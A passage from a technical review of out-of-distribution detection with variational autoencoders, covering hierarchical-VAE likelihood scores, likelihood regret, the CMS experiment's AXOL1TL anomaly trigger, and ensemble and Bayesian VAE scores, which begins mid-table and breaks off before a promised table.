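| FashionMNIST → SVHN | 0.999 | 0.785 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 → random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.054 |

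The background ratio works on FashionMNIST against MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN it still ranks most pairs backwards. Xiao, Yan and Amit attribute this to the ratio's reliance on differences in how well two models predict individual pixels. A VAE has to pass the whole image through a short code, which smooths out the background and reduces those differences.

Subtracting the compressed file length from the VAE's score detects the house numbers but fails almost completely on random pixels, which the plain likelihood separates perfectly. A VAE's likelihoods vary less between datasets than Glow's. For the CIFAR-10 models, the reported averages for photographs are 4.12 bits per dimension with the VAE and 4.05 with Glow, while those for random pixels are 5.98 and 9.38. Random pixels hardly compress, so their files take about 8 bits per dimension. Subtracting 8 gives them a score of −2.02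 with the VAE, so a photograph at the average of 4.12 is rated more anomalous than random pixels if its file takes less than 6.14 bits per dimension. With Glow, random pixels score 1.38, which is still high enough to flag them as out-of-distribution.

The VAE's figure for random pixels is puzzling, however, because no model can average fewer than 8 bits per dimension when every colour value is independent and uniformly distributed. Either the noise images or the units must differ from the paper's description, so this failure may be due more to the set-up than to VAEs.

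The table also shows that taking a ratio can worsen a score that already works, as with FashionMNIST against SVHN. *Resultant* likewise distinguishes "hard" dataset pairs, where ratio methods help, from pairs where plain likelihood is already perfect.

### Codes in several layers

A hierarchical VAE can supply the second model itself. It has N layers of codes, with z₁ nearest the pixels and z_N at the top, and generates an image from the top down:

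p(x, z) = p(x|z₁) p(z₁|z₂) ⋯ p(z_N)

Havtorn and colleagues used two designs. In the simpler one, the encoder works in the opposite direction, computing z₁ from the image, z₂ from z₁, and so on. They expected the lower layers to learn general features such as edges and the upper layers to learn what the image depicts.

To check this, they trained one model on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, gave both the same images, and measured the correlation between the two encoders' features. The correlation was strong in the early layers and fell in the later ones. The models had therefore learned much the same low-level features from different datasets, so those features can do little to help tell the datasets apart.

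They also looked at what each layer contributes to a reconstruction. In a model trained on CelebA, they took only the upper codes from the encoder and let the model generate the lower ones. As the model generated more of the layers, a pair of sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. The reconstruction moved towards what was most common in the training data. When they gave handwritten digits to a model trained on clothes and repeated the process, the reconstructions came to resemble clothes.

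The upper layers have little influence on the ELBO, partly because they are small. In the greyscale model, z₁ has 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 entries, z₂ has 16 and z₃ has 8, so z₁ accounts for 98.5% of the code. The KL term is a sum over layers,

KL = E[log q(z₁|x)/p(z₁|z₂) + log q(z₂|z₁)/p(z₂|z₃) + log q(z₃|z₂)/p(z₃)]

and each logarithm is itself a sum over the entries of that layer. An upper code that is highly unusual for the training data can therefore have less effect on the total than ordinary variation in z₁. Havtorn and colleagues extend this argument to the exact likelihood, but only for a decoder without noise and with assumptions about how each layer stretches its input.

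### Replacing the lowest codes

The score of Havtorn and colleagues measures how much an image's likelihood bound falls when the model has to generate the lower codes itself. Write "low" for the k lowest codes and "high" for the rest. The encoder supplies the high codes, and the low ones come from the model's own conditional prior, p(low|high). This gives a different lower bound on the log-likelihood,

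Lₖ = E[log p(x|z) + log p(high) − log q(high|x)]

which the paper writes as L^{>k} and takes from earlier work on BIVA, a deep hierarchical VAE. With k = 0, the encoder supplies every code and the bound is the ordinary ELBO. With a larger k, the model has less information about the particular image, so the bound is usually looser.

The average bits per dimension show how the bound changes:

| Images scored | Full model | k = 1 | k = 2 |
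|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST model: clothes | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 |
| FashionMNIST model: digits | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 model (BIVA): photographs | 3.46 | 8.74 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 model (BIVA): house numbers | 2.35 | 6.62 | 25.1 |

The greyscale figures are low because the model treats every pixel as black or white. Replacing z₁ lowers the log-likelihood by 0.056 bits per dimension for clothes and 0.284 for digits, or about 44 and 223 bits per image. The digits start with the higher likelihood but lose far more because the upper codes lead the model to generate details that suit clothes.

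Using Lₖ alone as the score helps only a little. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.268 for the ELBO and 0.593 for L₁. (For L₂ the paper gives both 0.533 and 0.712.) Havtorn and colleagues therefore subtract the looser bound from the ELBO:

score = L₀ − Lₖ

A high value is suspicious. Like the ordinary ELBO, Lₖ equals the log-likelihood minus a KL divergence from the true posterior:

L₀ = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

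Lₖ = log p(x) − KL(p(low|high) q(high|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels log p(x), the term that had ranked the images backwards:

score = KL(p(low|high) q(high|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The first divergence is large when the codes the model generates from the upper layers fit the image badly. The second measures the encoder's error, which importance sampling brings close to zero.

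The score still depends on the pixels after this cancellation. The true posterior p(z|x) depends on how well each code reconstructs the image, so the score contains the difference between two reconstruction terms. A detailed photograph, even a familiar one, may lose a lot when the model has to fill in its texture. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the average loss with k = 1 is 5.3 bits per dimension for familiar photographs and only 4.3 for house numbers, so the score would tend to rank them backwards. With k = 2, the losses are 16.2 and 22.8, which is the right order.

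On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the score with k = 1 had an AUROC of 0.964, or 0.984 with 250 importance samples. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a simple hierarchical VAE reached 0.811 with k = 2, and BIVA, with ten layers here and a bidirectional encoder, reached 0.891. The same paper reports 0.833 for Serrà and colleagues' file-length score with the simple model. These results are for the k that worked best against each unfamiliar dataset. Likelihood regret had similar results but requires refitting the encoder to each image, which Havtorn and colleagues' score does not.

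Removing low-level detail also helped the FashionMNIST model detect other unfamiliar images. Compared with the plain ELBO, it raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.974 for handwritten Japanese characters, and from 0.261 to 0.954 for characters from many alphabets, drawn in white on black. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.941 for photographs of toys with their brightness inverted, and from 0.992 to 0.939 for a model trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10.

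Havtorn and colleagues acknowledge that their score would probably fail if the familiar and unfamiliar data differed in low-level statistics but not in what they depict. A photograph of a familiar object taken with a noisy sensor might be such a case. They suggest another bound that keeps the encoder's lower codes and draws the upper ones from the prior, but did not test it. Someone who needs to detect both camera faults and unknown objects would therefore need a second score.

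### When the upper layers carry no information

The score works only if the upper codes contain information about the image. In posterior collapse, the encoder returns nearly the same distribution as the prior whatever the input, so the code says almost nothing about it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, trace this to the training objective. Averaged over the training data, the KL cost of the upper codes is

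mutual information between x and high + KL(q(high) ‖ p(high))

Mutual information measures how much information the upper codes carry about which image the model received. Training penalizes this information, and the reconstruction term offsets the penalty only if the information improves the reconstruction. Once the lower codes are enough to rebuild the image, the best solution is for the upper codes to carry no information about it.

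Other causes may contribute. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that letting the encoder learn its variance can lead to collapse in a linear hierarchical VAE with two levels. Its experiments suggest that the results also predict what happens in nonlinear models.

Li and colleagues demonstrate collapse in a five-layer model trained on FashionMNIST. When the model used only the top one or two codes from the encoder, almost all its reconstructions were the same T-shirt. A familiar shoe and an unfamiliar digit both match that T-shirt poorly and receive high scores, so the detector can't separate them. Havtorn and colleagues had tried to prevent collapse with connections that skip a layer and a training rule that leaves a small part of each layer's KL term out of the loss early in training.

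Li and colleagues change the reconstruction term instead. Their objective averages it over every possible number of replaced layers:

(1/N) Σₖ E[log p(x|high codes above layer k)] − KL terms

where k runs from 0 to N − 1. The model now has to rebuild each training image from the top code alone as well as from all the codes together, so leaving the top code empty lowers the objective.

They also want to avoid choosing k. Their adaptive ratio adds up the increase in Havtorn and colleagues' score at each layer, multiplied by a weight:

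adaptive score = Σₖ wₖ (scoreₖ − scoreₖ₋₁)

The weight wₖ is the reconstruction log-likelihood with k layers replaced, divided by the log-likelihood with k − 1 layers replaced. If the log-likelihood is −100 with no layers replaced, −110 with one and −330 with two, the first step gets a weight of 1.1 and the second gets 3. The layer where most of the information is lost therefore gets the largest weight. The rule makes sense only if these log-likelihoods are negative, as they are for discrete pixel values. A continuous density can have a positive logarithm, and the weights could then change sign.

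With three layers, the adaptive score had an AUROC of 0.926 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the 0.930 for k = 2 and far above the 0.684 for k = 1. With five layers it had 0.942, slightly below the 0.958 for the best fixed k. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the five-layer model reached 0.980, about the same as Havtorn and colleagues obtained. Much of the improvement on colour images comes from the new training objective. With the same score and k = 2, three other kinds of hierarchical VAE reached only 0.752 to 0.863 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

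House numbers were an easy case. Against other photographs, the three-layer CIFAR-10 model had AUROC values of 0.721 for CelebA's faces, 0.633 for scenes, 0.634 for flowers and 0.830 for a second collection of faces. An ordinary hierarchical VAE with the same adaptive score had values between 0.398 and 0.452 on all four, so the new objective helped considerably, but the results for scenes and flowers are still too weak for a practical detector. This may be because the upper codes of a model trained without labels capture a picture's general layout better than its subject.

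### Dividing the code among the layers

The size of each layer also affects how much information it can hold. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, fix the total number of latent dimensions, b, and make each layer r times the size of the one below it. Layer i of N then has

lᵢ = b(1 − r)rⁱ⁻¹/(1 − rᴺ)

dimensions, rounded to a whole number. With b = 32, three layers and r = 0.5, this gives 18, 9 and 5. A small r leaves the top layer too little room to describe an image, while a large one lets it store details that it should leave out.

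They prove under general assumptions that a best ratio r exists, but the proof doesn't give its value, so they trained models with r set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The best was 0.75 for FashionMNIST (layers of 14, 10 and 8 dimensions), 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10 (layers of 170, 43 and 11 dimensions). These settings outperformed Havtorn and colleagues' layer sizes and several designs in which the layers grew or stayed about the same size. For each training set, the same ratio was best against nearly all the unfamiliar datasets. The choice of ratio made little difference on easy datasets, such as characters from other alphabets.

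Williamson and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the image and the top code. It was low at r = 0.1, where detection was worst, which fits Li and colleagues' account of collapse. But it kept rising with r after detection stopped improving. For CIFAR-10, detection was best at a ratio far below the one that preserved the most information. Preventing collapse is therefore not enough, because a top code that records too much detail can bring low-level features back into the score.

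The comparison may not keep the size of the code constant. The total of 32 dimensions matches Havtorn and colleagues' greyscale model, which has layers of 8, 16 and 8, but the lowest layer of that model has 8 dimensions at each of 14 × 14 positions. If Williamson and colleagues kept that grid, increasing the lowest layer from 8 to 14 dimensions raised its entries from 1,568 to 2,744. Some of the improvement could then come from a larger code rather than a better division of dimensions among the layers.

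## What happens when an unfamiliar input is encoded and reconstructed

A VAE trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will also turn a photograph of a house number into a code, and its decoder will turn that code back into a picture. The code's position in the latent space depends on how the encoder extrapolates.

Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, distinguish four outcomes. The encoder may place an unfamiliar image far from the codes of familiar images or among them, and in either case the decoder may reconstruct it badly or well. A distant code or a bad reconstruction shows that the image is unfamiliar. The image is hard to detect when its code lies among those of familiar images and the decoder reconstructs it well.

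That case is possible because an unfamiliar image's code can lie among the codes of familiar images without matching any of them. If it did match one, the two images would get the same reconstruction. In a space with many dimensions, even the codes of familiar images lie far apart. If the decoder's output changes quickly from one code to the next, codes in the gaps can decode to pictures unlike any in the training set.

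A decoder variance that grows with distance from the training codes can't flag an unfamiliar image that is encoded close to them. The variance depends only on the code, so a shoe and a digit with the same code would get the same variance.

### The width of the encoder's distribution

The encoder could still indicate that an input is unfamiliar by returning a wide distribution over codes. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, tested this with a VAE trained on MNIST. They gave it images from other datasets and scrambled images that combined pixels from different digits, and measured the width of each distribution by averaging the encoder's standard deviations over the entries of the code. The distributions were about as narrow as for ordinary digits, and the reconstructions looked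 much like those of ordinary digits.

A second VAE, trained on chest X-rays, received X-rays with increasing amounts of blur or noise. Its width stayed low and almost constant even when the original picture was no longer recognisable.

A simple model shows that the encoder is not entirely to blame. Suppose the code has a single entry z with a standard Gaussian prior, and the decoder's mean is w·z, where w is a fixed pattern of pixels. With a decoder variance of s² for every pixel, the exact posterior has variance

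1/(1 + ‖w‖²/s²)

The image x does not appear in this formula, so even a perfect encoder would return the same width for a digit, an X-ray and random noise. With a nonlinear decoder the width can vary, but it depends mainly on how steeply the reconstruction changes around the chosen code, and that steepness may be unrelated to how unfamiliar the image is.

Catoni and colleagues' repair, the explaining-away VAE, adds one more latent variable, a positive number g that multiplies the decoder's whole output. In the simple model, the posterior variance of z for a given g becomes 1/(1 + g²‖w‖²/s²). If ‖w‖²/s² is 99, the variance is 0.01 for g = 1, about 0.5 for g = 0.1, and 1, the same as the prior, for g = 0. For a linear decoder and a code with D entries, they derive

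g²(D + log g) ∝ ‖x‖² cos²(x, x̂)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the cosine measures how closely it matches the image in direction. An image that the decoder cannot match has a small cosine and therefore a small g, which widens the posterior.

The new model's width increased for unfamiliar images and for blurred or noisy X-rays. Another experiment blended pairs of digits, and one would expect uncertainty to be highest midway between the two. With the new model, it was highest there for 44 of the 45 pairs of digit classes, compared with only 14 for the standard VAE. Two methods that leave the generative model unchanged, training with several codes per image and randomly switching off units at test time, did not solve the problem.

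The formula contains ‖x‖², which measures contrast here, so g can be small for a faint but familiar image and large for an unfamiliar image with high contrast. That makes sense for a posterior, since a faint image contains less information about its code. But a detector that used the posterior width as its OOD score would treat low contrast as a sign of unfamiliarity.

### Why a good reconstruction proves little

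In *Likelihood Regret*, VAEs trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 reproduced MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers surprisingly well, unlike the MNIST model that turned everything into digits. How well a VAE reconstructs unfamiliar images therefore varies from model to model.

An autoencoder can reconstruct an unfamiliar input accurately, as the linear case without noise shows. Its reconstructions all lie on a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, and the reconstruction error is the distance from the input to that surface. If the training data occupy a short stretch of a line, a point a thousand times further along the same line still has an error of zero. In an image model, general features such as edges and shading may span a surface that contains many pictures the model was never trained on. Simple images are also easier to reconstruct than detailed ones, whether or not they are familiar,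 as the Gaussian VAEs tested on CIFAR-10 against SVHN showed.

A larger code lets the decoder reproduce more unfamiliar images, but a very small one blurs familiar images too. A different measure of error can help. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that training on squared error gave blurred reconstructions of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST images. They had more success with LPIPS, which compares images by their features in a pre-trained network instead of pixel by pixel.

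### Likelihood regret

Instead of asking how good the reconstruction is, Xiao, Yan and Amit ask how much better the encoder could have done. Their score, likelihood regret, takes four steps for each image:

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder by gradient descent to raise the ELBO of this one image.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
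4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and flag the image if the gain is large.

The trained encoder should already be close to the best choice for a familiar image. Suppose refitting the encoder to each image raises the ELBO from 689 to 692 nats for a familiar boot and from 720 to 760 nats for an unfamiliar digit. The digit has the higher ELBO before and after refitting, but its regret, the increase in ELBO, is 40 nats, compared with 3 for the boot.

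If both estimates are ELBOs, log p(x) cancels, as it does in the hierarchical score:

regret = KL(q_trained(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q_refitted(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The regret is the part of the encoder's error that refitting can remove, so it misses an unfamiliar image that the encoder happens to handle well. In practice, the method estimates both log-likelihoods by importance sampling. With unlimited samples, both estimates would approach log p(x) and the regret would fall to zero, so the score also depends on the number of samples.

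The experiments compared two versions, one that refits the whole encoder and one that adjusts only the mean and standard deviation for the image. They also included an older score that combines the reconstruction error with the code's distance from the familiar codes. The AUROC values were:

| Trained on → unfamiliar | Error and code distance | Regret, code only | Regret, whole encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
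| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.877 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| FashionMNIST → Japanese characters | 0.955 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.279 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | 0.027 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.576 | 0.690 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN (scenes) | 0.527 | 0.640 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 → a single uniform shade | 0.431 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 → random pixels | 0.983 | 0.922 | 0.994 |

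Regret was the only score in the comparison that never ranked a dataset backwards. It did worst on faces and scenes, a result that Xiao, Yan and Amit attribute to textures similar to those in CIFAR-10. Training with KL-term weights from 0.1 to 10 made little difference.

The decoder has to stay fixed while the encoder is refitted. Refitting both lowered the AUROC to 0.124 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and to 0.195 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A refitted decoder can learn to reproduce almost any single image, so the gain no longer depends on whether the image is familiar. When only the encoder changes, the short code prevents this.

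The computation took just under 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as one importance-sampled likelihood estimate. Scoring 10,000 images at that speed takes about 50 minutes, which may be acceptable for medical scans but not for a system that receives thousands of inputs per second.

### Keeping the code and the reconstruction apart

Huang, He and Lui's method needs no refitting. They point out that a VAE's likelihood estimate multiplies p(x|z), which reflects the reconstruction, by p(z), which reflects how ordinary the code is. A very good reconstruction can therefore hide an unusual code, and an unusually central code can hide a bad reconstruction. Their likelihood path method keeps three numbers separate:

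u = ‖x − x̂‖, v = ‖μ(x)‖, w = ‖σ(x)‖

One detection method summarises each image with three numbers: the size of the reconstruction error, the length of the encoder's vector of means, and the length of its vector of standard deviations. A conventional outlier detector, fitted to these numbers for the training images, then looks for unusual values. *Inference, Fast and Slow*, a later version of the work, explains that the detector needs enough information to recognise unfamiliar images, but uses few numbers because conventional density estimators get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

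The length v is used instead of the distance to the familiar codes, which would be slow to compute. This works if familiar codes lie near a sphere around the origin, and Huang and colleagues adjust the training to encourage that. But length ignores direction, an objection that Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) raise to a similar score for flows in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. In five dimensions, for example, the code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the same length as (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and they argue that a detector should perhaps flag the first code. The two codes are equally likely under an exact standard Gaussian, so the objection matters only where familiar codes favour some directions over others, as a trained encoder's codes may.

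Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Its main idea follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image are at least m apart, the VAE reconstructs the familiar one with an error of at most e, and the decoder's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between codes. If the two codes are d apart, then

reconstruction error of the unfamiliar image ≥ m − e − L·d

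With m = 10, e = 1, L = 2 and d = 3, the error is at least 3. So an unfamiliar image can be reconstructed without a large error only if its code is some distance from the codes of familiar images. The theorem adds a condition on how far apart two images can be if the encoder gives them similar codes. It also leaves out a small fraction of each dataset so that the two distributions can overlap.

L may be large, which weakens the bound. With L = 5 in the same example, the bound is −6, which rules out nothing. This is the hard case from the start of the section. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that constants such as L are hard to determine for a real network. The theorem shows which properties make detection possible, but not whether a particular VAE has them.

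The tests used the small VAEs from the likelihood regret experiments. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.08 for the ELBO. Against CIFAR-100 it was 0.62, and against CIFAR-10 photographs flipped left to right it was 0.53. On FashionMNIST against MNIST it was 1.00, but the ELBO reached 0.87, so that pair was much easier here than in most earlier experiments.

A variant uses two VAEs. It takes the reconstruction error from one whose code has only one or two entries, and the lengths v and w from another whose code has about a thousand. The small code should make unfamiliar images hard to reconstruct, while the large one should keep their codes separate from those of familiar images. On most pairs of different datasets, the variant did no better than a single VAE.

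### Distances to class prototypes

With class labels, a VAE can learn a separate region of codes for each class. Orglmeister and colleagues give each class a prototype, a learned point in the space of codes, and train the encoder to place images near the prototype of their class. To classify an image, the model scores each class as −(d/2)², where d is the distance from the image's code to that class's prototype. This function is nearly flat near a prototype, so codes can spread out there and keep the details needed for reconstruction.

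The OOD score combines a distance ratio with the LPIPS reconstruction error. The ratio is the distance from the input's code to the predicted class's prototype, divided by the sum of the code's distances to all prototypes. With two classes, a code at distances 1 and 9 gets 0.1, while a code midway between the two prototypes gets 0.5. The method rescales both parts using familiar validation images and takes the larger, so a high value of either can flag the input as OOD.

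Orglmeister and colleagues tested this VAE on the OpenOOD datasets. For MNIST, the AUROC was 0.999 on the near group and 1.000 on the far group. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.800 and 0.906, and for CIFAR-100 it was 0.653 and 0.742. A detector that uses distances to the nearest neighbours in an ordinary classifier reached 0.799 and 0.822 on CIFAR-100. The prototype model also classified only 48.8% of familiar CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with about 77% for most of the other methods.

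It did better on images from a camera on a commuter train. After training on images of people and trains, it identified false detections that showed neither with an AUROC of 0.888, among the best of the methods tested. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute this to the images showing similar objects from similar angles.

### A particle detector that scores the latent code

Protons collide 40 million times a second at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but the CMS experiment, one of its large detectors, can store only about a thousand of these collisions per second for detailed analysis. A first selection stage, the Level-1 trigger, must pass on or discard each collision within four microseconds, and discarded collisions can't be recovered. Most of its algorithms select events with particular signatures, so they could discard a kind of event that nobody expected.

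In May 2024 CMS began taking data with AXOL1TL, a trigger algorithm based on a VAE. Gandrakota (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*, describes its design. The inputs are the momenta and directions of up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four muons and four electrons or photons, together with a measure of missing energy. CMS trained the VAE on collisions from 2023 that it had recorded without selecting for any signature. The code has eight entries, and the anomaly score is the sum of their squared means:

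score = μ₁² + μ₂² + ⋯ + μ₈²

The score is the part of the KL term that depends on the means, apart from a factor of ½. Only the encoder runs in the trigger, which makes the network smaller and faster on the reconfigurable chips that CMS uses. The score also requires no random sampling.

Without the decoder, the trigger can't detect a bad reconstruction. It also depends on the encoder placing unusual collisions far from the origin, because they would get the lowest possible score if the encoder returned the prior for them. The inputs probably help, because unusual collisions often have more particles or higher energies than ordinary ones. Gandrakota reports that the scores tended to rise with the number of objects in a collision.

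A trigger that accepts 1,000 collisions per second keeps one in 40,000, a far stricter threshold than most image tests use. At that rate, AXOL1TL's estimated efficiency gain over the rest of the Level-1 trigger was 46% for a hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson into four bottom quarks.

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that in 2024, AXOL1TL and a second anomaly trigger, CICADA, selected more than four billion collisions, with a computing time of 50 to 80 nanoseconds each. The conventional Level-1 algorithms also selected at least four fifths of these collisions, but would have missed the other almost 740 million. According to Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, the events that only the anomaly triggers selected took up less than 1% of the total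 Level-1 rate.

Among the collisions that AXOL1TL selected, pairs of muons show clear peaks at the masses of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. The selection increases the proportion of the rarer Z bosons more. This confirms that the score favours rare, energetic events, but it isn't evidence of new physics. Vami describes searching the new data as the next step.

The CMS Collaboration also reports that both triggers are more likely to select collisions with many particles and high energies, which conventional triggers usually collect anyway. The scores shift when the detector's response or the number of simultaneous collisions changes, so the triggers need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. Thresholds chosen to control the selection rate kept the triggers usable in 2024.

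CMS has since changed the score. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, uses the squared reconstruction error instead of the encoder's means. At the same total rate, it accepts more of most simulated signals than the fourth version did. The update also added a network that extracts features from the inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the score. ATLAS, another experiment at the collider, still runs only the encoder in the first stage of its anomaly trigger, GELATO, because chip resources are limited. GELATO was selecting only one collision per second at that stage, with a target of 500.

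CMS also uses reconstruction error to search stored data, where speed matters less. In one analysis that Vami describes, a VAE learned to reconstruct ordinary jets from their 100 highest-momentum particles. High-mass collisions would have scored as anomalous just because they are rare, so CMS used a different threshold for each mass and then looked for a peak among the most anomalous 1%. The largest excess, at 4.9 TeV, was 2.3 standard deviations above the expected background, too small to count as a discovery.

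## Averaging over many possible models

Most of the scores so far come from a single trained VAE, even though other models would fit the training data about as well. These models should give similar likelihoods to images like those in the training data, but their likelihoods for unfamiliar images may differ. The spread of their likelihoods can therefore serve as an OOD score based on epistemic uncertainty.

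Suppose three VAEs trained on pictures of clothes give the following log-likelihoods, in nats, to a boot and a handwritten digit:

| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot | −101 | −100 | −99 | −100 | 1 |
| Digit | −110 | −90 | −70 | −90 | 400 |

The mean still ranks the digit as more likely than the boot, just as averaging five Glow models still gave house numbers the higher likelihood. The variance separates the two images easily. In practice, the variance is useful only if the models extrapolate differently, and models with the same architecture and training data may all make the same mistake.

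### Ensembles and WAIC

The simplest way to get several models is to train several times. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five models on the full training set from different starting weights, which takes five times as much computation as training one. Their score combines the mean and the variance:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

A low WAIC suggests that an input is unlike the training data. In the example above, the boot scores −101 and the digit scores −490. WAIC stands for Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a formula for estimating how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data.

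With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.075 to 1.00, and against CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997. With VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, it raised the AUROC against MNIST from 0.423 to 0.766, but the KL term of the ELBO alone reached 0.871. The FashionMNIST ensemble failed until Choi and colleagues reduced the weight on the KL term during training from 1 to 0.1. WAIC also detected images altered on purpose to raise their likelihood, to which a single VAE almost always gave higher likelihoods than to in-distribution images. On credit card transactions, however, WAIC detected fraud hardly better than a single VAE (0.947 compared with 0.946).

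Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC worked. When they fitted ensembles of simple Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, just as the likelihood does. Glow places the codes of house numbers closer to the centre than those of CIFAR-10 photographs, so WAIC should have accepted the house numbers, but it rejected them. They suggest that the likelihoods of images so different from the training data depend heavily on the starting weights and other details of training.

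Other researchers could not reproduce the gains. Nalisnick and colleagues report in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that they failed to replicate WAIC's performance. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also used five models, and their co-authors included Alemi, one of the three who had proposed the score. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested it with five VAEs. The AUROC values were:

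| Experiment | Trained on → unfamiliar | Likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Glow | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Morningstar and colleagues, Glow | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| Choi and colleagues, VAE | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| Morningstar and colleagues, VAE | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.931 | 0.950 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, VAE | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.557 | 0.541 |
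| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, VAE | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 |

WAIC also made some detectors that already worked worse. For a Glow model trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, Morningstar and colleagues found that WAIC lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.802. Over all their dataset pairs, its average rank among the methods was 3.06, compared with 2.2 for the plain likelihood, where 1 is best.

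A variance estimated from only five models is imprecise. If the log-likelihoods are Gaussian, the standard error of the estimate is about 71% of the true variance, compared with about 10% for 200 models. The relative size of the mean and variance terms also depends on the unit. Dividing every log-likelihood by 3,072, as for bits per dimension, divides the mean by 3,072 but the variance by more than nine million, so the variance term becomes negligible. These weaknesses could account for some of the conflicting results, but none of the papers tests this.

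### Sampling the decoder's weights

A Bayesian VAE draws its models from the posterior over the weights, θ:

p(θ|training data) ∝ p(training data|θ) p(θ)

The prior p(θ) describes which weights are plausible before training, and the likelihood favours weights that fit the data. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato draw samples with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which treats the weights like a ball rolling over a landscape where better settings lie lower. Gradients from small batches of images push the weights downhill, as in ordinary training, but momentum and added noise keep them moving. Over a long run, the weights should spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The gradients are computed using the ELBO in place of the exact likelihood.

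They save the weights once per pass through the training data, skipping the first, so a single training run produces an ensemble. One version of their model has a single encoder and many sampled decoders, while the other also samples encoders.

To score an image, they divide each model's likelihood by the sum over all M models, which gives weights w that add up to 1. The disagreement score is

D(x) = 1/Σw²

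If all the models assign the image the same likelihood, D equals M. If one model assigns it a far higher likelihood than the others do, D is close to 1, and the image is suspicious. In the example with three models, the boot's weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so D is 1.96. The digit's weights are almost exactly 1, 0 and 0, so D is 1.00.

The score can also be interpreted as indicating how much the posterior would change if we added the image to the training set. By Bayes' rule, w would be the new probability of each sampled model, and D would estimate how many of the M samples still represent the posterior usefully. A familiar image barely changes the posterior because the model has already learned from many like it, whereas an unfamiliar one should make most of the sampled models improbable.

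The version that samples both networks had an AUROC of 0.921 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.814 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.557 and 0.574 for the likelihood of an ordinary VAE. In a harder test, the unfamiliar data were two of the ten FashionMNIST classes, left out of training. Averaged over five choices of classes, the AUROC was 0.683, or 0.693 with a single encoder. Both scores are better than the likelihood's 0.565 but still poor.

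### A broader test of Bayesian VAEs

Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, compared SGHMC with two other ways of sampling decoders. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight by maximising a second lower bound, much as a VAE does for its codes. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the values the weights take during the later passes of ordinary training. Glazunov and Zarras drew 200 decoders with each method and tested the two usual dataset pairs in both directions.

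They also proposed a simpler score, the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods across the decoders, where a high value is suspicious. The AUROC values were:

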